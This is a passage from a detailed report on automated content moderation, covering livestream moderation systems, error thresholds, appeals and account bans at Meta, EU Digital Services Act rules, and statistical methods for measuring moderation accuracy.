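A review queue is little use for a livestream that ends in twenty minutes. Live video is also harder to check automatically. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) points out that a platform can't match new footage against fingerprints of known files, so it has to rely on less dependable models that predict what an image shows, or on other signals such as an audio transcript.

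A platform can check material before publishing it, or publish it first and correct mistakes afterwards. Stream's *Architecting Real-Time Moderation for Live Video*, a guide from a company that sells such software, recommends doing both. In live chat, a small classifier checks each message before anyone sees it, and a slower check later reconsiders the message in context. For video, the time available depends on the stream's delay in reaching viewers. A language model that reasons for over a minute, as DeepSeek did in Dong and colleagues' tests, can only do the later check.

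Fast systems wrongly remove some content and miss some violations. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) found both errors in an audit of automated hate speech moderation on Twitch, a livestreaming platform.

Cost is the other reason to start with a small model. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a cascade for platforms that receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day. A small model excludes videos that look low-risk from further review, and a large model that can interpret images and text judges only the rest. If the large model costs 100 times as much per video as the small one, running it on a million videos costs as much as 100 million small-model checks. If the small model checks all the videos first and passes on 5%, the total falls to the equivalent of 6 million.

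The saving comes with more missed violations. If the small model passes on 95% of violations and the large one catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Improving the large model cannot recover the 5% it never receives. Those are likely to include violations that a large model is best at recognising, such as hostility in polite words, because they look harmless to a small one. The first filter should therefore pass on anything with even a slight chance of being a violation, and staff should regularly send a random sample of what it discards to the large model or to a person.

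### A livestream system in service

In *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams*, Yew, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built and deployed with others at TikTok and its parent company. It cuts each stream into 20-second clips and examines the pictures, sound and transcribed speech in two ways at once.

A classifier looks for known kinds of violation, mainly unauthorized broadcasts of films, television or sports matches. Meanwhile, a search compares the clip with a library of past violations and retrieves the most similar ones. A second model then checks whether each match is real, since two innocent streams may share a background or screen layout. The system also checks whether several consecutive clips match the same earlier stream in the same order, which is much stronger evidence than one match.

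Running the large multimodal language model on live streams would take too much computing power, so Yew and colleagues used it only to train small models. These learned to reproduce its outputs and some of its internal values, a method called distillation. The table shows how distillation affected the classifier. Each column gives the share of violations the classifier caught when the platform set the threshold to reach a given precision.

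| Classifier | Caught at 80% precision | Caught at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 71% | 55% |
| Small model, trained on human labels only | 57% | 40% |
| Small model, also taught by the large one | 67% | 47% |

Distillation closed most of the gap at 80% precision and about half of it at 90%. For the search, Yew and colleagues report 76% recall at 80% precision in their summary, but 66% in the detailed results for the model that judges the matches. Combining several clips may explain the difference.

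The classifier takes about 0.4 seconds per clip on average and the search about 4 seconds. Neither can start until the clip has been recorded, so something that happens at the start of the clip may be more than 20 seconds old before either returns a result. That is fast enough to stop someone rebroadcasting a football match, but too slow to stop viewers seeing a sudden act of violence.

In a long-running comparison between users with and without the system, the classifier reduced views of unwanted streams by about 4%, and the search reduced them by another 2% to 4%. These are modest gains for a system that catches two-thirds of violations in tests, probably partly because TikTok's other tools and staff were already stopping many of these streams. Automatic enforcement also uses the stricter threshold, at which the classifier catches fewer than half of violations.

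That threshold aims for 90% precision, and people check detections in the bands from 70% to 85% before the platform acts. This resembles the worked example, except that precision is an average over everything above the threshold, while the formula applies to each individual post. If most of the removed clips are almost certain to be violations, precision can be 90% even though the clips just above the threshold are only 60% likely to be violations. A platform that wants to be 90% sure of every removal needs a considerably higher threshold.

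### Who decides what a mistake costs

Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a wrongful removal and the harm of a missed violation, even if nobody chose that ratio. A platform that removes posts only when they are at least 90% likely to be violations is acting as though a wrongful removal were nine times as bad as a miss. If it lowers the threshold to 50% after a scandal, it is treating the two errors as equally bad.

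Companies usually decide how much each kind of error counts, and they can most easily measure their own losses. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on the business they expected to lose when customers left because of it. By that measure, missing a threat against someone who can't take their business elsewhere costs nothing, and neither does wrongly removing a small group's posts, unless enough of its members leave. A platform could instead publish the ratio it uses to weigh wrongful removals against missed violations under each rule, and let users argue about it. On a member-run forum, the moderators could choose the ratio themselves. People who disagree about the value of free speech might still agree that deleting a joke is about as bad as leaving up two insults.

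The calculation changes again if the platform can label a post with a warning instead of removing it. Suppose a needless label does 2 units of harm and a label on a real violation cuts its harm from 5 to 2. Labelling then results in 2 units of harm whether or not the post breaks the rules, so without human review the platform should label posts whose probability of being a violation is between 0.4 and 0.8 and remove only those above 0.8. This compromise depends on readers paying attention to the label.

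Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, argue that a platform can't count on that. In their model, a sender knows something about the world and sends a message, a moderator can block, alter or label it, and a reader then decides what to do. They call a policy robust if it changes the outcome and the reader can't undo that change. A reader can ignore a label and act on the original message as before. A policy is robust only if it removes information so that nobody can reconstruct the original from what is left.

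They also prove that readers may have a reason to ignore a label. For any policy that removes no information, some consistent set of beliefs would make a reader both willing and able to act as if the policy didn't exist. For instance, someone who believes that fact-checkers label posts out of bias, without regard to the truth, will think it sensible to ignore the labels. In the example above, the label would then prevent no harm, and leaving the post alone would always be better than labelling it.

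Removing dangerous information also prevents its good uses. Kominers and Shapiro imagine instructions for a bomb that also work as a recipe for fertiliser. Deleting them prevents both the explosion and the better harvest. A platform can prevent the harm and keep the benefits only if the benefits don't depend on what it deleted. To prevent the harm, it must also delete every copy, including coded versions, and even then a reader may find the same instructions on another site.

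The argument shows only that readers can ignore a label, which makes it weaker as practical advice than as mathematics. Kominers and Shapiro themselves cite survey experiments in which people believed statements less when they were marked as false. In one, this held even for people with little trust in fact-checkers. A platform that wants to lower average harm can reasonably use a label that half its readers heed. But someone determined to build a bomb won't heed a label, so the case for removal is much stronger for dangerous instructions.

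The theory also has an exception for rules about how people express themselves. If the harm of a slur is that its target has to read it, hiding the word prevents that harm, whatever readers believe about the moderator. For insults, nudity and gore, a cover that readers must click through can therefore prevent much of the harm that removal would prevent, and it does less damage when the model is wrong.

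## Notices, appeals and users' trust

A platform will remove some posts that its rules allow, whatever threshold it chooses. The author learns of the removal from a notice, which may be the only explanation they get.

### From the notice to the restored post

A useful notice identifies the post, the rule and the penalty, and tells the author how to appeal. Many notices leave out some of this. One user complained on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that Meta links to a section of its guidelines without specifying what in the post broke them.

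A language model could write a specific reason for every removal, but it might not be the real one. In Chance and Chang's tests, models borrowed phrases from a new definition to justify opposite labels. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Bending the Rules*, using the legal distinction between rules, such as a 50 mph speed limit, and standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Facebook's hate-speech policy became steadily more rule-like, at least until 2025, but they argue that language models enforce it more like a standard, adapting to the context of each post in ways that nobody wrote down. The notice then cites a rule, although the model in effect applied a standard.

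Explanations seem to affect what people post next. Huang's *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) cites Katsaros, Kim and Tyler, who report that users who got some explanation for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored, cites earlier research that found explanations guided behaviour about equally well whether a person or a bot wrote them.

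An appeal can help an author only if the second review differs from the first. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Oversight Board warns that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same case through the same automated process. A different reviewer or new information can change the result. On the town forum, the person who wrote "Only a clown would call that fair" could explain that they meant the mayor, whom the original rule allowed people to insult. The Board suggests exploring tags such as "it's satire" or "it's news reporting", so that users can point to the exception they think applies.

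If an appeal succeeds, the platform restores the post and should also cancel any strike (a mark against the account) that came with the removal. Meta's strikes last a year, and the company disables accounts with too many, so a strike left over from a mistaken removal could contribute to a later ban.

A successful appeal doesn't change the model, which will probably remove the next identical post too unless somebody edits its prompt, adds the reversed decision to its precedents or retrains it. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues recommend that platforms use reversed decisions to find policies they apply inconsistently, adjust automated thresholds and update moderators' training. They work for a body that settles such disputes and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the idea. One reversal is a poor reason to change a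 threshold, but twenty reversals involving satire suggest that the model isn't applying the exception for satire. However, authors appeal only against action on their own posts, so a platform that learned only from their appeals would tend to become increasingly lenient.

### Whom people trust to decide

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and described each as the work of paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered the expert panels the most legitimate. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation*, reports that they considered algorithms the most impartial of the four but less legitimate than the experts.

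Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. A nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans rated imaginary juries that would decide whether content was harmfully misleading. Respondents again saw experts as more legitimate than ordinary people or an algorithm. They rated lay juries as more legitimate when the juries were larger, politically balanced and able to discuss the case, and the highest-rated lay juries came close to the experts.

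Both studies asked people to rate a description. Ozanne and colleagues' 2022 experiment, summarised in Newswise's *Users Question AI's Ability to Moderate Online Harassment*, was more lifelike. Nearly 400 people believed they were testing a new social network and logged in at least twice a day for two days. Each saw one bot, posing as a user, harass another in a comment that was either clearly or ambiguously abusive. The site attributed the moderation to other users, to AI or to no named source. Participants were more doubtful about AI's decisions and its accountability, but only when the comment was ambiguous. The participants were bystanders, so people whose own posts are removed might react differently.

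Attitudes to AI also vary from person to person. Penn State reports that people who distrust other people tend to trust AI's classifications more, apparently because they think of machines as accurate and free of ideology. Experienced technology users trusted AI less because they doubted it could follow nuances of language. These opposite tendencies may explain why some experiments find no overall preference. *Human vs. Machine*, a research summary by the software vendor Unitary, describes one experiment in which people trusted human moderators no more than AI. They trusted the system more when people and AI decided together, or when users could give feedback on its list of forbidden words.

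Katsaros and colleagues have since tested language models in several roles, with participants playing users whose post had been removed. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* reports that participants thought worse of language models than of people as moderators, but that the models helped build trust when they explained a decision and discussed the policy with the user. A platform might therefore gain more trust by using a language model to answer complaints than by advertising that one makes its moderation decisions.

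### Being right and being heard

People may reject a decision because they think it is wrong or because nobody listened to them. Pan and colleagues found that how legitimate people considered a decision depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had made it. This limits what a polite notice can achieve, since the people who most need persuading are those who disagree.

Users may disagree with a removal even when it is correct. Someone who posts abuse may sincerely believe that the rules allow it, and a correct removal will annoy them as much as a mistaken one. Greater accuracy won't earn that person's trust, but a clear reason and a chance to reply might. To separate the effects of accuracy, explanations and replies on trust, researchers could take posts that clearly break or clearly follow a rule, remove some of each, and vary whether the author gets a reason and whether they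 can respond. If a chance to respond raised trust as much after wrongful removals as after correct ones, platforms would have to be careful, because a pleasant appeals process could make people content with bad decisions.

Clear rules can help before anyone has to appeal. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) followed 5,225 subreddits for more than five years and used software to find comments about how moderators ran them. Members' views of the moderation improved immediately after a subreddit added a rule, but the effect typically faded after about six months. Subreddits whose rules described what people may do got more favourable comments than those that emphasised prohibitions. The researchers adjusted for size and topic, but moderators who add a rule may make other improvements at the same time.

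Abuse that stays up also reduces trust. The University of Vienna's *Tackling Misleading Incivility Online* describes evidence that uncivil comments harm political trust and users' well-being, and warns that moderation at odds with users' expectations can discourage them from taking part. The Oversight Board's June decision cites research on harassment of women journalists in which 30% of those surveyed censored themselves and 20% withdrew from all online interaction. A survey of a platform's current users would miss people who had already left.

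### Huang's case for legitimacy

Huang argues that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy, because accuracy presupposes a right answer that everyone could recognise. Even judges often disagree about the right answer. In the 20 years to June 2024, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases. At least one judge dissented in 26 of them, and seven were decided by a single vote.

Huang divides moderation into easy cases and hard ones. A case can be hard because the facts are complicated, the rule is vague, the rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, or different rules support different outcomes. In easy cases, the platform should be accurate, fast and open about what it does. In hard ones, it should give reasons for its decision and let the people affected take part, so that the losing side has grounds to accept the result.

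Huang sees limited use for language models in making decisions, because experts handle hard cases better and cheaper tools handle easy ones faster. Huang would rather use the models to sort hard cases from easy ones, explain decisions, gather context for reviewers and talk to users. The argument about cost is weaker than it was in 2024, since platforms can now train small models to imitate large ones. Separating hard cases from easy ones fits the experiment on harassment, in which people doubted AI only when the comment was ambiguous.

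It is less clear whether platforms could hear so many people. Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users in the European Union had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems by February 2026. If those complaints arrived over two years and a person spent two minutes on each, the work would take 5.5 million hours and require about 1,700 full-time staff across all the platforms. Spending half an hour on each, enough to consider an argument and write a proper answer, would require about 26,000 staff. If only a tenth of the cases were hard enough to need half an hour and the rest took two minutes, about 4,100 people could do it. That would be expensive but possible for some of the world's richest companies.

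The platform would still have to find the hard cases. Huang suggests looking for posts where a model's confidence is low or its answer differs from a person's. Low confidence alone is an unreliable sign, because the models that Lu and colleagues tested gave confident answers on tweets that human annotators disagreed about. Comparing the two answers is safer, and Huang would limit this screening to appeals and posts that an earlier tool had marked as uncertain.

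In urgent hard cases, such as a post that may be a death threat, the platform should hide the post first and hear its author afterwards. Acting before a hearing is harder to justify when it affects an account that supports someone's business.

Huang's argument probably undervalues accuracy in appeals. Many people who complain about bans say they never posted what the company accuses them of posting, and aren't asking for a subtle balance between free speech and safety. If they are right, they need somebody to check what they posted.

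### The account bans of 2026

Meta can permanently disable an account after one violation that it considers egregious, such as a post containing child sexual exploitation, or after the account accumulates too many strikes. *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several disputed bans that the *New York Times* reported in July.

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Meta never told her which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, writing, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over.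 She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *Times* intervened.

Users who win an appeal can lose their accounts again. Slashdot quotes a 2025 BBC report about a man who got his Instagram account back with an apology from Meta. Hours after the BBC asked the company about his case, Meta banned him from Instagram again, and from Facebook as well. He regained his Facebook account two days later but remained banned from Instagram.

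More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals. Some users are refused so quickly that they doubt anyone read their appeal; one reader told AARP that the answer came within minutes. Sources differ on whether AI or people now make these decisions. According to Constantin, Meta announced in March that AI would take on more enforcement and appeals, and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. Notebookcheck reports that Meta says people make these decisions.

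Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* raised, and that its new ones make fewer mistakes than human staff. If the older tools did ban them, the five cases aren't evidence that language models ban people wrongly. But Roberts didn't address the appeals in his reply. Whichever tool had banned Rodney, a person who looked into the case could have discovered the hacking. Meta has reason to be careful about restoring accounts, since hackers used its AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May.

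In June, the Oversight Board decided that Meta had been right to disable an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that the pictures were credible threats, but criticised how Meta had treated both the journalist and the man who ran the account.

Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly. The journalist had to complain through employees she knew. Their first intervention led Meta to remove only a sexual insult, and the company did not identify the threats until they intervened again. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

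The delay also gave the account holder fewer chances to learn what he had done wrong and change his behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but only by blocking live broadcasts, which is a weak penalty for threats in ordinary posts and no penalty for someone who never broadcasts. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts, so its next step was a permanent ban. The published rules were also confusing, because one page set a 30-day block on creating content at five strikes and another set it at ten.

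More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms. Many came from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them, or who denied ever posting anything like the child exploitation material it cited. Others said their appeals were refused within moments. These people chose to write in, so their comments can't show how often bans are wrong, and the Board called many of the experiences anecdotal. The case was a pilot, and the Board made no formal recommendations. It set out principles for the industry, including giving banned users detailed reasons, disclosing the role of automation, accepting written arguments and prioritising human review in borderline cases.

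Poor explanations also lead people to suspect political motives. In October, the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of the Instagram account for "No Kings", a movement that protests against President Trump. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that Meta blamed technical glitches while critics complained of suppression. A public record of what had failed would let outsiders judge which explanation was right.

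Bans can raise questions even when a person, rather than AI, makes the decision. In December, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a review of a ban that began with a human reviewer's decision. The Instagram account's name included a racial slur, and it had no posts, only a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation. Meta would ordinarily have removed such a picture from a post, but it took the profile picture as a sign of the account's purpose. The user didn't appeal.

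### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of these protections compulsory. When a platform restricts a post or account, Article 17 requires it to give specific reasons, including the facts it relied on, the law or rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how the user can seek redress. Article 20 gives users, including those whose reports the platform rejected, at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

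The Act leaves some doubt about how much a person must do. A moderator who approves hundreds of a model's recommendations an hour takes some part in each decision but hardly reviews the cases. If software alone rejected Hanson's appeal, as Constantin's account suggests, the rejection would appear to breach Article 20.

Hanson could also have gone to an outside body, regardless of what Meta's message said about further review. Under Article 21, national regulators certify independent bodies to settle disputes, usually for free for the user. Platforms pay for the procedure and must engage in good faith, but the decisions don't bind them. Article 15 requires regular reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by EU language, which could expose a system that works well in English and badly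 in Polish. Under Article 24, platforms also report how many outside disputes they faced, how these ended and what share of the decisions they carried out.

Platforms vary widely in how often they comply with outside dispute bodies. Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights, one such body in Berlin, on how often platforms ended up treating content as it recommended. The rate was nearly 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

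### What reversal rates measure

Platforms reversed nearly 50 million, or about 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. The outside bodies reverse an even larger share. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six large platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. According to RTÉ, the Centre's start-up grant came from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, though the Centre insists it is independent of Meta. In the table, a decision for the user means the Centre disagreed with the platform.

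| Dispute | Decisions | For the user |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up a post that someone had reported | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes in which the Centre reviewed the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| The same, plus default decisions | 10,285 | 88% |

The Centre issues a default decision in the user's favour, without judging the case, when the platform doesn't supply the content. It issued 7,378 of these, mostly about suspended accounts. The 88% therefore mainly reflects how often platforms failed to supply content. User Rights decided 84% of its concluded cases against the platform, but that figure also includes many procedural decisions.

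The 35% figure for suspensions could mislead in the other direction. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and saw the content in fewer than 3% of them. MyJoyOnline reports that Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. If platforms found it easier to supply evidence for bans they could defend, the remaining bans would include a higher share of mistakes.

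Even with complete evidence, appeals wouldn't be a random sample of removals, because users choose whether to appeal. In the earlier example of a million posts, the system removed 5,000, of which 500, or 10%, were permitted. Suppose 30% of users whose permitted posts were removed appeal, compared with 5% of users whose posts broke the rules. The platform gets 150 justified appeals and 225 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 40% of these 375 removals, four times the true share of wrongful removals.

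More generally, if a share *e* of decisions are wrong, and people appeal against wrong decisions at rate *a* and correct ones at rate *b*, then perfect review gives

reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

The 30% reversal rate in the EU would fit an error rate of 30% if users were equally likely to appeal right and wrong decisions, or about 10% if they were four times as likely to appeal wrong ones. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they sometimes reverse a reasonable decision because the user has supplied new information.

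Outside bodies hear an even narrower selection of cases. A user has to know that the body exists and, at the Appeals Centre, fill in a form in one of seven languages. The Centre also excludes disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright and child sexual abuse material. It would probably not hear a case like Rodney's, even though few false accusations do more damage.

Disputes about posts left up are just as selective. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of the 1,433 cases (70%) it reviewed in which the platform had left up a post reported as hate speech. These disputes came from organisations as well as individuals, and groups that monitor hate speech probably submit the clearest violations they find. Platforms may well still be right to reject most reports of hate speech.

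## How the errors are measured

Appeals can't show how often a platform is wrong, because users choose which decisions to contest. A fair estimate needs a set of posts that wasn't selected through appeals, and the correct decision for each one. Researchers and platforms test these systems in six main ways, each of which leaves something out.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
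| Fixed benchmark: every system labels the same posts | Which system does best on those posts | How often each would err on a real platform, where the mix of posts is different |
| Paired test: one feature changes, such as the rule or the group named | Whether that feature affects the decision | How often it matters in practice |
| Test on later posts | Whether accuracy falls over time | Why it fell, if the mix of posts changed too |
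| Silent trial: a new system judges live posts without acting on them | How its decisions would differ from the current ones | Violations that both systems miss, and how users would react |
| Outside audit | What happened to violations, whatever the company reports | Why a particular post disappeared |
| Random sample of live content | Error rates in service | Much about rare violations, unless the sample is huge |

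Benchmarks can greatly overstate how well a detector works on real posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available hate-speech detectors on three kinds of material, using average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The detectors averaged 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on tweets drawn at random from a single day. Part of the drop occurs because violations made up only 0.7% of the random tweets. A system that ranks posts at random has an average precision about equal to the share of violations, so 9.4% is much better than chance. But random tweets are what a platform has to moderate, and on them no detector had both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold.

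A silent trial uses the platform's own traffic. Suppose a new model and the current system agree on 990,000 of a day's million posts. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so staff can find out which is better by labelling a sample of the 10,000 posts on which they differ. This takes little labelling, but it measures only the difference between the systems and won't reveal threats that both miss.

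Outsiders can rarely run a trial like that, but they can track what happens to posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used a copy of one day's public tweets from September 2022 that other researchers had saved about ten minutes after posting. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of them, and five months later the researchers checked which were still online. About 20% of the hateful tweets were gone. That figure doesn't measure recall, because the data don't distinguish tweets that Twitter removed from those that users deleted, and other tweets had disappeared nearly as often. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, a hateful tweet was about 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone, with a margin of error that includes zero. The audit predates moderation by current language models, but the method would work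 on any system whose posts researchers can still collect.

### Precision, from a sample of removals

Meta has published its method for estimating precision:

1. Draw a sample of the posts that the company acted on.
2. Have people label each one as violating or not violating. Two people may read the same post, with a third as a tiebreaker.
3. Divide the number that truly broke the rules by the number in the sample.
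4. Give a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the draw.

For a sample of *n* removals with estimated precision *p*, the usual approximation to that interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In the earlier example of a million posts a day, the platform removes 150,000 posts in a month. If staff recheck 1,000 of them and find that 900 were removed correctly, precision is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 92%. To narrow the interval to one point either side, they would need to recheck about 3,500 posts. The sample needed hardly depends on the platform's size, so a company with billions of users can also measure its precision by rechecking a few thousand posts.

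The interval doesn't account for the reviewers' own mistakes, which Meta acknowledges can affect the result. Meta's measure also leaves out a minority of its enforcement actions, which could have a higher error rate.

### Recall, from everything left up

To estimate recall, staff have to sample the posts that the platform left up, because these include the missed violations. In the example, the platform leaves up nearly 30 million posts in a month, and 15,000 of them, or about one in 2,000, are violations. If staff read a sample of 1,000 posts, they will probably find one violation or none.

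Suppose they read 100,000 and find 50. Chance alone could have produced that count if the true average were anywhere from 37 to 66, which corresponds to between 11,000 and 20,000 missed violations in the month. The platform correctly removed 135,000, so its recall is between 87% and 92%. For recall *r* and a sample containing *k* missed violations, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × *r*(1 − *r*)/√*k*

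The margin depends on how many misses staff find, not how many posts they read, which is why measuring rare violations takes so much reading. The same is true of prevalence. The table compares the three measures, using Tonneau and colleagues' deliberately cautious assumption that three people read each post at 100 posts an hour.

| | Precision | Recall | Prevalence by views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 removals | 100,000 posts left up | 100,000 views |
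| Result | 900 correct | 50 missed violations | 50 views of violations |
| 95% interval | 88–92% | 87–92% | 0.037–0.066% |
| Reading time | 30 hours | 3,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Sample for a narrower interval | 3,500 for ±1 point | 620,000 for ±1 point | 770,000 for ±0.005 points |

At the $20 an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assume for English, measuring one rule for one month costs $600 for the precision sample and $60,000 for the recall sample.

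Pinterest needs fewer labels because it makes some posts more likely to be sampled than others. Dobi and colleagues describe how a post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from the company's existing classifiers. To correct for this, a post that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. In a simulation, adding the risk score made the interval 46% narrower, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. Relying on the score much more heavily made the interval wider, because a few low-scoring posts then had very large weights. The method is weak on violations that the classifiers score as low-risk. These are rarely drawn, so most samples will contain none of them and the estimate will usually be a little too low.

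The reviewers' mistakes matter much more here than they do for precision. Suppose they catch every violation in the sample of 100,000 but also wrongly mark one permitted post in 1,000. They will report about 150 missed violations instead of 50, and the platform will conclude that its recall is 75%. A standard correction, which Dobi and colleagues use when the errors become too large to ignore, is

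true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *f* is the labeller's false-positive rate and *s* is its recall. In the example, a measured rate of 0.15% becomes 0.05% again. Unfortunately, estimating an *f* of 0.1% to within 0.02 points would itself take about 96,000 checked posts.

Rechecking only the posts that the first reviewers marked as violations, 150 in this case, usually takes less work. Tonneau and colleagues rechecked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. This removes false alarms but can't recover violations that the first reviewers overlooked. To guard against inattention, the researchers also hid four known examples in each batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch if an annotator missed one.

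### Whose judgment counts as right

All of this assumes that each post has a right label. Moderators' past decisions are the easiest labels to obtain, but they often conflict. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million actions in the public moderation logs of 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones. About one action in seven belonged to a case in which moderators or their bots had contradicted one another. Often a bot had removed a comment and a person had restored it. One filter that blocked "tren" as part of a ban on transgender topics removed a comment containing the word "entrenched".

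Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as the right answer. That is reasonable where a person corrected a bot, but in other cases the last action may also be the only one. Of the six language models they tested, the best had an F1 of 0.61 on undisputed decisions by people, and about 0.51 both on cases where people had disagreed and on undisputed decisions that involved a bot. Some of the undisputed decisions involving a bot were probably mistakes that nobody had noticed, and a model that got them right would have been counted as wrong.

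Experts on the written policy give more consistent labels than ordinary reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set labelled by such experts. Measured against the experts' labels, the majority vote of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 points more accurate than a single reviewer. Comparing reviewers with each other as well as with the experts helps find the source of errors. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the experts, they have probably misread the rule in the same way and need retraining, whereas disagreement among reviewers may mean the rule itself is unclear.

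An expert label shows whether a decision followed the company's policy, not whether users would accept it. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Arabic speakers judged posts that Facebook had removed, first by Facebook's rules and then by their own opinion. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 under the rules and 0.37 without them. Even though these annotators shared a language, they often differed about what the rules required.

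Statisticians call this kind of score kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is needed because raw agreement is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two careful people each read the same 10,000 posts and flag 100, but only 50 of the flagged posts are the same. They agree on 99% of all posts, but chance alone would produce about 98% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.5. If the first person's labels are the reference, the second person's precision and recall are both 50%. A model with the same precision and recall would look very inaccurate, although it would be doing as well as the second person.

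Real figures are close to this example. When Tonneau and colleagues' annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, their kappa was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. In one analysis of 423 tweets that at least one annotator had called hateful, all three had called only 103 hateful. In the Bluesky test, Majumdar and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts, more than the 27 finally counted as violations. With so few violations, a few different rulings could have changed a model's recall by many percentage points.

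The definition of hate speech can affect the results more than the choice of annotators. *HateDay* put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.7%, while the later study, which sampled tweets from the same day, put it at 0.29%. The samples were not identical, but the gap is probably mainly because the first study counted attacks on political groups as hateful, while the second followed Twitter's policy, which didn't protect them. A similar mismatch may have hurt GPT-5.1's results in the second study, where it reached high recall only at very low precision. The prompt told it to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, but the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement, so some of its false positives may have been correct under the prompt's broader definition.

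A single final label discards useful information about how much reviewers disagreed. Chance and colleagues cite research that models individual annotators' views instead of forcing them into one answer. A platform could, more simply, report a system's scores separately for posts on which reviewers were unanimous and posts on which they split. It should also publish how one reviewer scores when judged against the others, so that readers can tell whether a precision of 60% is poor or about as good as people can manage.

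### When a model checks its own work

Few companies will pay for 3,000 hours of reading per rule every month, so language models are taking over the labelling too. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut Pinterest's labelling costs by more than a factor of ten. In March 2026, Meta said that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with its next reports, while it was also deploying more advanced AI for enforcement.

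If the same model moderates posts and labels the random sample used to measure errors, its errors can go uncounted. Suppose someone posts a threat in a new code that the model doesn't recognize. The model leaves the threat up and labels it harmless again when it appears in the sample, so nobody counts a missed violation. Similarly, if the model wrongly removes a joke and later labels it a violation, nobody counts a wrongful removal.

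In the million-post example, the system wrongly removes 500 posts and misses 500 violations each day. If the labelling model repeats 80% of those mistakes and makes no others, it will detect only 100 errors of each kind. The platform will then report precision and recall of 98% when both are really 90%.

Using a different company's model helps only partly, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The overrating was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own provider. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) adds that developers can make an evaluation circular unintentionally, for example by training a system on data that the evaluating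 model helped produce. It recommends human annotators as a safeguard.

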